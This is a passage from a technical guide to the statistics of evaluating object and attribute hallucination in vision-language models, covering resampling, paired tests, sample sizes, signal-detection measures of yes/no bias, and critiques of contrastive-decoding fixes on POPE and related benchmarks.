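Here m is the average number of questions per group, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar results are within a group. With three present probes per photograph and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4. The 1,500 probes give as much information as about 1,070 independent ones, and InternVL's standard error for the hit rate rises from 0.64 to 0.75 percentage points.

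The size of this problem varies. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a text-only study, the same adjustment widened the intervals by 11% to 27% without changing the ranking of the models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%.

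### Resampling by image and by entity

Bootstrapping does not require a separate formula for each score. The evaluator simulates new benchmarks by drawing from the existing one, as follows for POPE.

1. Draw 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats. Each one brings along all its present and absent probes.
2. Recalculate H, F, d′ and c from the drawn photographs, with the log-linear correction.
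3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of each score as its 95% interval.

Recent benchmarks use this method. *SPARC* (2026) resamples whole images 5,000 times, and *RAVEN-Bench* (2026) resamples pairs of videos, each with all twelve of its questions. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) also resamples whole images, because its 536,781 recorded answers come from only 2,253 images.

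To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same photographs for both in each draw and recalculate the difference, as *SPARC* and *RAVEN-Bench* do. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is less precise because it ignores that the same photographs are hard for both.

Resampling by image shows how much the results might change with new photographs of the same kinds of object, but not with other kinds of object. If a model is especially prone to report chairs, the many chair questions in POPE's popular set will repeatedly test that one weakness.

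An evaluator generalizing about objects should therefore also resample by entity, drawing whole categories with all their probes. If the intervals from resampling images and resampling entities differ, the wider one is safer. A more exact method adds the variances from these two procedures, then subtracts the variance from resampling single questions, because both include it.

### Comparing two models on the same probes

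When two models answer the same probes, only those on which one is right and the other wrong can separate them. McNemar's test uses just these. Suppose model A has 1,350 hits on 1,500 present probes and model B has 1,320. On 90 probes only A reports the object, and on 60 only B does. The test statistic is

(90 − 60)/√(90 + 60) = 2.45

If the models had equal hit rates, a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Treating the hit rates as if they came from separate sets of questions gives only 1.75, which is not enough to establish a difference.

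The evaluator should run McNemar's test separately on present and absent probes. A combined test compares only overall accuracy, so it would miss the difference between two models if one had more hits and equally many more false alarms. McNemar's test also assumes independent questions, so the bootstrap is safer when there are several probes per photograph. Both methods require knowing which probes each model got right. Published totals don't include this, which is why the comparison of InternVL and PaliGemma2 had to treat their results as unrelated.

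Comparing many models can also produce false differences. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, and about seven of those pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, adjusts for this across every pair a user could have reported, not only the ones that look interesting.

### How many probes to use

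Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ between two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, with one fixed reply per question,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. Miller's example has V = 1/9 and a difference of 3 percentage points, which requires about 969 questions.

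For yes-or-no answers, V is D − δ², where D is the share of probes on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the models disagree on 10% of present probes, detecting a 3-point difference in hit rate requires about 860 such probes, and detecting a 1-point difference requires about 7,800. With three probes per photograph and a design effect of 1.4, the 3-point difference requires about 1,210. The same calculation applies separately to absent probes, so the whole set must be about twice as large.

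Measuring d′ to within 0.2 takes about 440 independent probes of each kind if H is 84% and F is 16%. If H is 99% and F is 14%, close to InternVL's rates on the corrected key, it takes about 1,570 of each. For a model that good, adding harder present objects would be more useful than adding more easy ones.

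## Finding why one kind of error outnumbers the other

With enough probes, an evaluator can be confident that a model's false-alarm rate is higher than its miss rate, or the reverse. The criterion measures this imbalance but not its cause. A model that reports 40% of absent objects as present may have a low presence threshold, but its absent probes may also have been harder than its present ones, or the answer key may be wrong.

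### Five causes and the checks that separate them

The comparison has to use error rates instead of counts, because even a model with no bias toward answering yes or no will produce more false alarms than misses if the set has more absent probes than present ones. The table lists the results expected from each cause and the check used to determine whether that cause is responsible.

| Possible cause | If false alarms dominate | If misses dominate | Deciding check |
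|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | many "absent" objects are really there | many "present" objects are not there | people who haven't seen the replies relabel a random sample |
| Unequal difficulty | absent objects are plausible, present ones large and clear | present objects are small or hidden, absent ones far-fetched | the imbalance shrinks or reverses on matched images |
| Expectation from context | errors gather on absent objects that suit the scene | errors gather on present objects that are out of place | test typical and untypical objects, both present and absent |
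| Presence threshold | the model reports all kinds of object too readily | it reports all kinds too reluctantly | the lean stays the same under reversed wordings |
| Yes-saying or no-saying | "yes" is too common | "no" is too common | the lean changes direction under reversed wordings |

The checks work best in this order because errors in the answer key distort all the later ones. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether various objects were made of steel. It answered yes for 45.5% of the objects labeled as not steel. But 18 of the 20 objects behind these false alarms looked metallic, and allowing for that reduced the rate to 4.5%. An evaluator who had started by reversing the wording of the questions would have been trying to explain a bias toward yes that hardly existed.

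Several causes can act at once, so it helps to record how much each step narrows the gap between the two error rates.

### LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's three sets

Chan and colleagues published the accuracy and yes-rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B on each POPE set. The other columns follow from those two figures.

| Set | Yes-rate | Hits (of 1,500) | Misses | False alarms (of 1,500) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
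| Random | 49.67% | 1,351 | 149 | 139 | 9.3% |
| Popular | 52.10% | 1,351 | 149 | 212 | 14.1% |
| Adversarial | 57.90% | 1,352 | 148 | 385 | 25.7% |

Nearly the whole rise in the yes-rate comes from 246 additional false alarms on plausible absent objects. The present probes are the same in all three sets, and the model's hits on them differ by only one. Someone who saw only the yes-rates might mistake the rise for a greater readiness to agree.

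A model that tends to say yes to every question would also say yes about far-fetched objects, such as those in the random set. mPLUG-Owl did so in 2023, with a false-alarm rate of 93% on the random set and 98% on the other two sets. LLaVA-1.5, however, made ten fewer false alarms than misses on the random set, a difference well within chance.

z(F) rises from −1.32 on the random set to −0.65 on the adversarial set. If the cut-off stayed the same, the average adversarial object gave the model about two thirds of a standard deviation more evidence than the average random one.

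Problems with the answer key explain only part of the rise in false alarms. Neuhaus and Hein judged 142 of the adversarial set's absent labels to be wrong or ambiguous. Even if LLaVA-1.5 said yes to all of these, it still raised 243 false alarms on the rest, compared with 139 on the entire random set.

These figures rule out a habit of saying yes uniformly, but not a habit of saying yes when unsure. Chan and colleagues propose that LLaVA-1.5 falls back on "yes" when its coarse impression of the input doesn't settle the question. The model's yes-rate was 42% on MME and 95% on Winoground, a test of captions that differ only in word order, although "yes" was the right answer to half the questions in both. Plausible absent objects are also the ones most likely to leave a model unsure, so POPE alone can't separate this explanation from expectation. Reversing the question to ask whether an object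 is absent could separate them, because a model that falls back on "yes" would then report absence more often.

### When expectation overrides the picture

An evaluator can learn more from wrong answers by recording in advance which wrong answer a model would give if it relied on typical examples instead of the picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* with altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas-style logo with four stripes. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" A tendency to say yes can't affect the answer to such a question.

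The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% correct, and 75.7% of all their answers were what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest. So about nine in ten errors matched the expected answer. Poor perception alone would probably have produced more varied errors, although some would still have matched, since the usual number of legs is only one away from the true number.

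When Vo and colleagues masked the background, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points. They conclude that the background prompts the expected answer. But masking may also make the altered part easier to find. Replacing the background with an unrelated but equally busy one would separate these explanations better.

### Blank images

To test whether a model favors one answer without visual evidence, the evaluator asks each question about its photograph and again about a plain gray rectangle. If the model reports nearly every object in the rectangle, it has a general bias toward answering yes. If it reports a chair but not a surfboard, it is probably relying on how common the objects are. If it reports nothing in the rectangle but reports a refrigerator in a photograph of a kitchen without one, the rest of the photograph must be contributing to the error.

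The color of the blank image seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues found that answers for gray, black, white and random-noise images correlated above 0.90. Because "no" is the correct answer when someone asks whether a gray rectangle contains a bench, the check can reveal a strong lean toward "yes" but can't rule out a weaker one.

A different test is to leave the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without images.

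GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Two evaluators could therefore get different blind baselines from the same model and questions if only one of them tells the model that the image is missing. Answers given without an image can also favor reporting a finding. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, it named a disease more often than it called the image normal.

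A model can use an image and still give the same answer with and without it. For example, a model that would guess "yes" for a refrigerator without the image will also answer "yes" when it recognizes one in the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats matching answers only as a proxy for ignoring the image. The comparison is most informative for absent probes that the model answers "yes" to without the image, because a model that uses the image should change its answer once the image is supplied.

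### A misplaced threshold or weak evidence?

Zhang and colleagues used blank images to study why models report colors, materials and states that an object doesn't have. They put yes-or-no questions to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 3,597 absent probes for each model. For every question, they recorded the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". They called this margin the visual signal when the model was given the photograph and the language prior when it was given a gray image.

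False alarms had a rank correlation of 0.755 to 0.835 with the visual signal, but only 0.066 to 0.177 with the language prior. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faulty visual signals explain these errors better than language priors do.

The high correlations can't support this conclusion. A model outputs "yes" exactly when its margin with the photograph is above zero, so the rank correlation between the margin and the answer depends only on the false-alarm rate p, and equals √(3p(1 − p)). The three models' overall false-alarm rates of 25.5%, 26.0% and 36.7% give 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835, which are exactly the published values. Any model with the same false-alarm rate would produce the same correlation, whatever caused its errors.

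The low correlations are more informative. They show that a model's lean on a blank image says little about which photographs will fool it.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether moving the cut-off helps. They subtracted a multiple of the blank-image margin from the margin with the photograph before reading off the answer. The table shows the effect on color questions, calculated from the published accuracies and false-alarm rates.

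| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84% → 72% | 34% → 22% | 1.41 → 1.34 | −0.29 → +0.10 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 84% → 67% | 32% → 15% | 1.47 → 1.46 | −0.26 → +0.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83% → 67% | 47% → 30% | 1.01 → 0.98 | −0.44 → +0.04 |

The correction moved the criterion and left discrimination almost unchanged, which fits the researchers' diagnosis of a misplaced threshold for color. But accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The threshold explains why false alarms outnumbered misses, but there were many errors of both kinds because d′ was low.

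On questions about materials, the same correction did not reduce false alarms for Qwen or InternVL. Zhang and colleagues infer that the visual signal is weak or wrong for materials such as rubber and leather. However, on a blank image, the models leaned toward "no" for these words or leaned neither way. Subtracting a negative margin makes "yes" more likely, so this correction could not have raised the cut-off for answering "yes", even if a higher one would have helped.

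A more direct check is to plot the margins of the present and absent probes for each word. If the two groups are well separated but zero does not fall between them, the problem is the threshold. If they overlap so much that no cut-off works well, the evidence is weak.

Weak evidence in the answer doesn't always mean that the model failed to perceive the property. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen's internal state at layer 28 of 36. The classifier made false alarms 10.8 percentage points less often than the model's own answers about materials, and misses 5.6 points more often. The model probably had some information about the material that its answers didn't reflect.

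*MissingBench-Verified*, the test with essential parts edited out of photographs, reports a similar result for Qwen3-VL-8B. A classifier using the model's internal state separated edited from original images better than the model's answers did. But the classifier may have detected the editing instead of the missing part. Among classifiers trained on single regions of the image, one for a region far from the removed part did about as well as one for the part's location, and both did worse than the main classifier.

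The same study shows that instructions can move a threshold. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 97.1% of the parts that were present and 70.6% of those that were absent. When it was told that it was a careful visual inspector and should work step by step, the rates fell to 92.5% and 54.4%. The model became more cautious, with its criterion rising from −1.22 to −0.78, but d′ hardly changed (from 1.35 to 1.33), so it got no better at telling complete objects from incomplete ones.

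### Comparing answers with free descriptions

If a model says "yes" only because someone asked about an object, it should not mention that object when it describes the image freely. Li and colleagues compared the models' answers with their free descriptions for the two 2023 models whose answers were fairly balanced.

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects denied when asked | 1,303 | 1,445 |
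| Of these, mentioned in captions | 0 | 5 |
| Objects mentioned in captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, confirmed when asked | 664 | 961 |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the answers reflect what the models perceive. But the captions were too short for the denied objects to be strong evidence, and a model that says "yes" to everything would also confirm every object it mentions. MiniGPT-4 also failed to confirm 73 of the objects it mentioned, but it can have denied at most five of them. The other replies may have been neither "yes" nor "no".

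How well a model answers questions about images only weakly predicts how well it describes them. Kaul and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.2 between the two, which rose only to 0.4 when the questions covered all 80 COCO categories for every image. They also compared three pairs of older and newer models, and the newer ones generally did better on POPE but slightly worse in their descriptions.

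When asked about all 80 categories, LLaVA-1.3 answered "yes" so often that only 7.7% of its yeses were right, compared with 58.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Yet 80.5% of the objects in LLaVA-1.3's descriptions were present, compared with 68.1% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.3's descriptions were also about as long and covered more of the objects present, so caution alone doesn't explain their accuracy. Most of its false yeses must therefore come from how it responds to questions.

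These findings don't contradict Li and colleagues' counts, because a model can confirm everything it mentions and still answer "yes" when asked about hundreds of things it would never mention.

Descriptions also need careful scoring. When a model mentions an object without claiming it is present, CHAIR counts the mention as a hallucination about half the time, and THRONE does so about as often. Hsu and colleagues found that such mentions make up about 5% of the objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B names. Real hallucinations make up only about 6%, so these scoring errors would inflate the count considerably.

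An omission from a full list is more informative than one from a short caption. In *MissingBench-Verified*, five models from 2026 were asked to list every visible part of an object, without being told which part the researchers were interested in. The table compares these lists with answers to a direct question about nearly the same images.

| Model | Present part reported when asked | Present part listed | Removed part reported when asked | Removed part listed |
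|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 86.4% | 29.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 89.0% | 45.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 88.5% | 53.1% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 88.1% | 54.9% | 42.7% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 49.4% |

Asking about a part by name made every model more likely to report it, whether or not it was there. But the models also listed many removed parts without being asked about them, so yes-saying can't explain most of these false alarms, and expectation is a more likely cause.

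### Which way models lean

In 2023, three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 later models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over the three sets, 12 of these had a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate. In Hong and Quan's 2026 tests, too, several models answered "no" more often than "yes".

Errors in POPE's answer key exaggerate this shift, because a correct "no" counts as a miss when the key wrongly lists the object as present. With the corrected key, the miss rate is higher than the false-alarm rate for only 7 of the 17 models.

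The lean toward "no" on POPE doesn't hold for all questions. According to *VaPR* (2025), versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL leaned toward "yes" on NaturalBench, and further training on pairs of better and worse answers shifted them toward "no". In Zhang and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-VL-3B leaned toward "yes" for some kinds of attributes and toward "no" for others.

| Attribute | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
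|---|---|---|
| Color | 16% | 34% |
| State | 26% | 26% |
| Material | 29% | 16% |

All nine models from 2026 in *MissingBench-Verified* raised false alarms far more often than they missed parts. This is evidence against a general reluctance to report things, but it doesn't establish a low threshold for reporting them, because the present parts were easy to see and the removed ones were strongly expected.

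Models that answer "yes" to everything have become rare. Many recent models tend to answer "no" on simple questions about common objects, but this tendency does not hold in general.

### When a lean is reasonable

A criterion of zero is best only if present and absent objects are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same. Otherwise, the best criterion follows from the equal-variance model that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* uses for memory tests. If x is the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two curves, the log of the odds that x favors presence is d′ × x. Reporting the object pays off once those odds exceed the ratio of the expected costs. The best criterion is therefore

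c* = ln[(P(absent) × cost of a false alarm)/(P(present) × cost of a miss)]/d′

Suppose a camera system checks a closed area for people. A person appears in 5% of the images, a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the model's d′ is 2.

1. The ratio of expected costs is (0.95 × 1)/(0.05 × 50) = 0.38.
2. Its natural logarithm is −0.97, so c* = −0.97/2 = −0.48.
3. This criterion gives a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.
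4. Over 1,000 images, the errors cost 460 units, compared with 547 for a neutral criterion.

On a balanced benchmark, this model would look biased toward reporting people, although its threshold suits its task. If both errors were equally serious, the best criterion for the same camera would be +1.47, and at that criterion the model would miss about two thirds of the people.

The same formula suggests why a model might learn to say "yes" too often. In VQAv1, the answer to 87% of the "Do you see a..." questions was "yes". If misses and false alarms count equally, the best criterion on those questions for a model with a d′ of 2 is −0.95. A model that learned this criterion would wrongly answer "yes" to 48% of the absent probes in a balanced set.

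A bias toward one answer can also raise scores on an unbalanced benchmark. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage, points out that when many of the test buildings are dangerous, a model that readily reports danger can gain accuracy without being any better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

Stating the base rate in the prompt does not reliably produce the best criterion. When Laubrock changed the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%, the ideal shift in a model's log-odds was 2 × ln 4 = 2.77. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, before training to follow instructions, shifted by 0.16 under one wording of the prompt. The trained version shifted by 5.61 under the same wording and by 10.65 under another. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are available, the evaluator can instead choose the cut-off on one set of labeled images and check it on another.

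## Testing whether a proposed fix improves perception

Choosing a better cut-off changes how readily a model says "yes" without changing what it perceives. Many published methods for reducing hallucination are meant to improve how a model uses the image, and their developers often test them on POPE. Accuracy or F1 on POPE can rise because the model uses the image better or because its cut-off is better.

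### How contrastive decoding works

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), a method that needs no further training, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. VCD runs the model twice on each question, once with the photograph and once with a copy covered in random noise. It then favors replies that are more likely with the photograph than with the noisy copy.

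For a yes-or-no question, let m be the log-odds of "yes" with the photograph and m′ the log-odds with the noisy copy. VCD replaces m with

m + α(m − m′)

where α sets the strength of the correction and is usually 1. Suppose a model leans slightly toward reporting a surfboard on an empty beach (m = 0.5) and leans further that way when noise hides the picture (m′ = 1.5). The new value is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the answer changes to "no".

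This only works if adding noise to the image makes the model rely more on associations learned in training. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, a model shown a black banana increasingly favors "yellow" and "green" as the noise increases.

Two later methods replace the noisy copy. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) introduces SID, which keeps only the parts of the image that get little attention in the model's early layers. All three methods also apply a plausibility constraint, which excludes any next token whose original probability is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's.

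Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points and attributed the gains to less reliance on expectation.

### Gains from saying yes more often

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compares these methods with two changes that were not meant to reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other outputs "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's random set with greedy decoding. The last four columns are calculated from the published accuracy and yes-rate.

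| Version | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | +0.19 |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.4% | 80.3% | 4.5% | 2.55 | +0.42 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | +0.59 |
| Close calls set to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | +0.35 |

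VCD, a method meant to reduce hallucination, raised accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly quadrupled the false-alarm rate. The unmodified model was biased toward "no", so shifting its answers toward "yes" added more hits than false alarms. Setting close calls to "yes" raised accuracy by 2.5 points. The added sentence raised it by only 0.5 points here, but by 3.5 points with LLaVA-1.5 13B, where VCD raised it by 2.5.

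Results on the other POPE sets confirm this explanation. VCD added about 130 hits in every set, but it also added about 85 false alarms on the random set, 120 on the popular set and 183 on the adversarial set. Accuracy therefore rose by 1.5 points on the random set and 0.4 on the popular set, and fell by 1.7 on the adversarial set.

Yin and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 on the noisy copies. Its hit rate on the random set fell from 76.3% to 54.9%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 2.1% to 1.5%, so the noise mainly made the model miss objects rather than imagine them. If a photograph gives m = −0.5 and its noisy copy gives m′ = −2, VCD's new value is +1, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes" whether or not the object is there.

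*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in its test of SAFE, a method that penalizes words whose probability depends little on the image. Compared with ordinary beam search, which tracks several possible replies at once, SAFE raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the adversarial set from 82.3 to 82.5. But accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.6%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 16.8%, so d′ fell from 2.06 to 1.88. Zhao and colleagues describe SAFE's precision on the random and popular sets as the highest, but beam search has higher precision on both in their table.

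### Gains from a weaker baseline

Leng and colleagues compared VCD with sampled answers, which are less accurate than greedy ones on POPE. The plausibility constraint alone removes much of that disadvantage. At its usual setting of a tenth, it excludes the less likely of two answers whenever that answer's probability is below about 9%. In an example from Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 gives "yes" a probability of 8.8% for a cell phone that isn't there. Sampling would produce that wrong answer about once in eleven tries, but the constraint rules it out.

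They also tested the constraint without any contrast between two inputs. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on the random set.

| Version | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 83.6% | 39.8% | 2.16 |
| Sampled, with the constraint only | 85.4% | 39.8% | 2.39 |
| Sampled, with VCD and the constraint | 87.8% | 46.4% | 2.37 |
| Greedy answers, unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.75 |

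Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain. Here it accounts for less than half of the gain in accuracy (1.8 of 4.2 points) but all of the gain in d′. The rest of VCD's accuracy gain comes from more frequent "yes" answers.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. *Self-Introspective Decoding* reports that VCD scores 86.8% on the random set against a sampled baseline of 84.8%, but 87.0% against a greedy baseline of 88.8%.

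### Selective correction or constant shift?

A method that corrects hallucinations should push the model away from "yes" more strongly when "yes" is wrong than when it is right. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLaVA-1.5 7B on all 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The unmodified model answered "yes" to about 3,710 of them, and about 260 of those answers were wrong.

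One test measures how far a method moves the log-odds of each "yes" answer. The score is an AUC, the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen wrong "yes" further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct one. A method whose effect doesn't depend on whether the object is present scores 0.5. To check that the test could detect a selective correction, the researchers built one from a classifier trained to predict whether the object was present, and it scored about 0.88.

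Their other test, a constant-shift control, adds the same number to the log-odds of "yes" for every question. Because this number doesn't depend on the image, adding it can only move the cut-off between "yes" and "no". The last column shows each method's accuracy when its average shift replaces the shifts for individual questions.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy with constant shift |
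|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 85.9% | 86.4% |

The unmodified model scored 85.5%, and the best constant, +0.84, scored 86.9%, higher than any of the three methods. Bendre and colleagues chose and scored that constant on the same questions, but fitting one number to 9,000 questions can't have inflated the result much. For VCD and SID, the variation from question to question made accuracy lower than it would have been with a constant.

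Bendre and colleagues conclude that the corrections are unrelated to hallucination. That is accurate for VCD, whose 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.49 to 0.55. The intervals for ICD and SID lie wholly above 0.5, so those two methods treat wrong and correct answers somewhat differently. For ICD, the difference is 0.11, which is too small to matter when the typical distance from the cut-off is 3.16. SID pushes both groups toward "yes", but pushes correct answers about twice as far. This could just mean that the push is larger where the original evidence was stronger, which would add no new information. SID's accuracy and yes-rate imply a d′ of 2.23, compared with 2.30 for the unmodified model, so there is no sign of a benefit.

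The AUC test also leaves out every question the model first answered "no", although most of the answers that VCD changes were "no" at first. The constant-shift control covers those questions, so it is the more useful of the two tests.

VCD does not shift every answer by the same amount, though Bendre and colleagues call it a "uniform translation". Its average shift over all questions was +1.23, so its average shift on the questions first answered with "no" must have been about −0.4. Much of the correction strengthens answers that the model would have given anyway. The constant shift is a baseline that VCD should beat.

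### What happens in captions

Captioning doesn't require a yes-or-no answer, so it offers a separate test. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images and measured the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
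| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate for every model. With 500 images, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But the constraint alone beat VCD for all three models, which is hard to explain if the contrast itself is useful. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's corrections with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5's rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%.

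Yin and colleagues found that contrastive methods also did worse when every version used greedy decoding. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's rate from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID raised it to 24.9%.

One result favors SID. Among LLaVA-1.5's ten most likely next words at each step, SID raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered the scores of 61% of the hallucinated ones, as intended. This effect did not appear in the other two models, and it was not enough to beat greedy decoding.

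### A fix that makes the model say no

Chan and colleagues tried to reduce yes-saying by changing LLaVA-1.5's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next step. Earlier studies had found that over 70% of this weight often goes to the system tokens, which come before the image and include a start marker and standing instructions. Chan and colleagues moved all the weight on these tokens to the image and the question in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, dividing it in proportion to what each already had.

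Here are the POPE results before and after the change, with everything except accuracy calculated from the published figures.

| Set | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.4% → 88.7% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 9.3% → 3.3% | 2.61 → 2.70 | +0.02 → +0.48 |
| Popular | 88.0% → 87.8% | 90.1% → 80.7% | 14.1% → 5.1% | 2.36 → 2.50 | −0.11 → +0.38 |
| Adversarial | 82.2% → 85.1% | 90.1% → 80.6% | 25.7% → 10.4% | 1.94 → 2.12 | −0.32 → +0.20 |

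The change lowers accuracy on the random set but slightly raises d′ in all three sets. On the random set, VCD instead raised accuracy and lowered d′.

Chan and colleagues think the model improved on the adversarial set because that set requires fine detail, which the model can use better after the change. A higher cut-off for answering "yes" would produce the same pattern. The model lost about 140 hits in each set and avoided 89 false alarms on the random set, 135 on the popular set and 229 on the adversarial set. Plausible absent objects had caused more false alarms before the change, so there were more to remove.

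The paired benchmarks provide another check. They contain many kinds of question, so d′ here measures how well the model distinguishes questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no".

| Benchmark | Yes-rate | Paired accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | 85.7% → 66.7% | 21.6% → 34.6% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| HallusionBench | 89.8% → 59.6% | 9.8% → 19.1% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
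| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 7.4% → 19.5% | 0.84 → 0.51 |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 30.8% → 21.5% | 1.67 → 1.59 |

Paired accuracy rose sharply wherever the model had been answering "yes" too often and fell on MME, where it had not. d′ fell on three of the four benchmarks and barely changed on the fourth. On NaturalBench questions answered with A or B, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. If the model had gained access to finer detail, it should have improved on these questions too.

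The method does reduce yes-saying in this model, but the benefit doesn't carry over reliably to others. The same change often made the bias worse in LLaVA-1.5 13B, and it never improved accuracy by more than half a point in Qwen2-VL 7B.

### Are the changes in d′ real?

The standard-error formula for d′, applied to 1,500 present and 1,500 absent probes, gives these intervals.

| Change | Difference in d′ | 95% interval |
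|---|---|---|
| VCD, random set | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.09 |
| Attention, random set | +0.09 | −0.10 to +0.28 |
| Attention, popular set | +0.14 | −0.03 to +0.31 |
| Attention, adversarial set | +0.18 | +0.02 to +0.34 |

These intervals are rough, like those for InternVL and PaliGemma2, because neither the two versions' answers nor the questions are really independent. The three attention results also use the same present probes, so they are not three separate confirmations.

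The equal-variance formula can also give a different d′ when only the cut-off has moved. For example, setting close calls to "yes" is equivalent to lowering the cut-off, yet it reduced LLaVA-1.5's d′ on the random set from 2.75 to 2.67. The points before and after this change imply a slope of about 0.77 for the line relating z(H) to z(F), which is within the range Cacioli found for text models. When the slope is below 1, lowering the cut-off reduces d′ and raising it increases d′. The changes in both studies were in this direction.

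That slope can predict what a change of cut-off alone would do. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, it predicts a hit rate of about 88% at VCD's false-alarm rate, but the actual hit rate was 85%, so VCD may have made this model slightly worse. For the other two models that Yin and colleagues tested, the predicted and actual hit rates were 84.4% and 83.6% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, and 77.0% and 78.3% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Both pairs are close enough that VCD could have only moved the cut-off.

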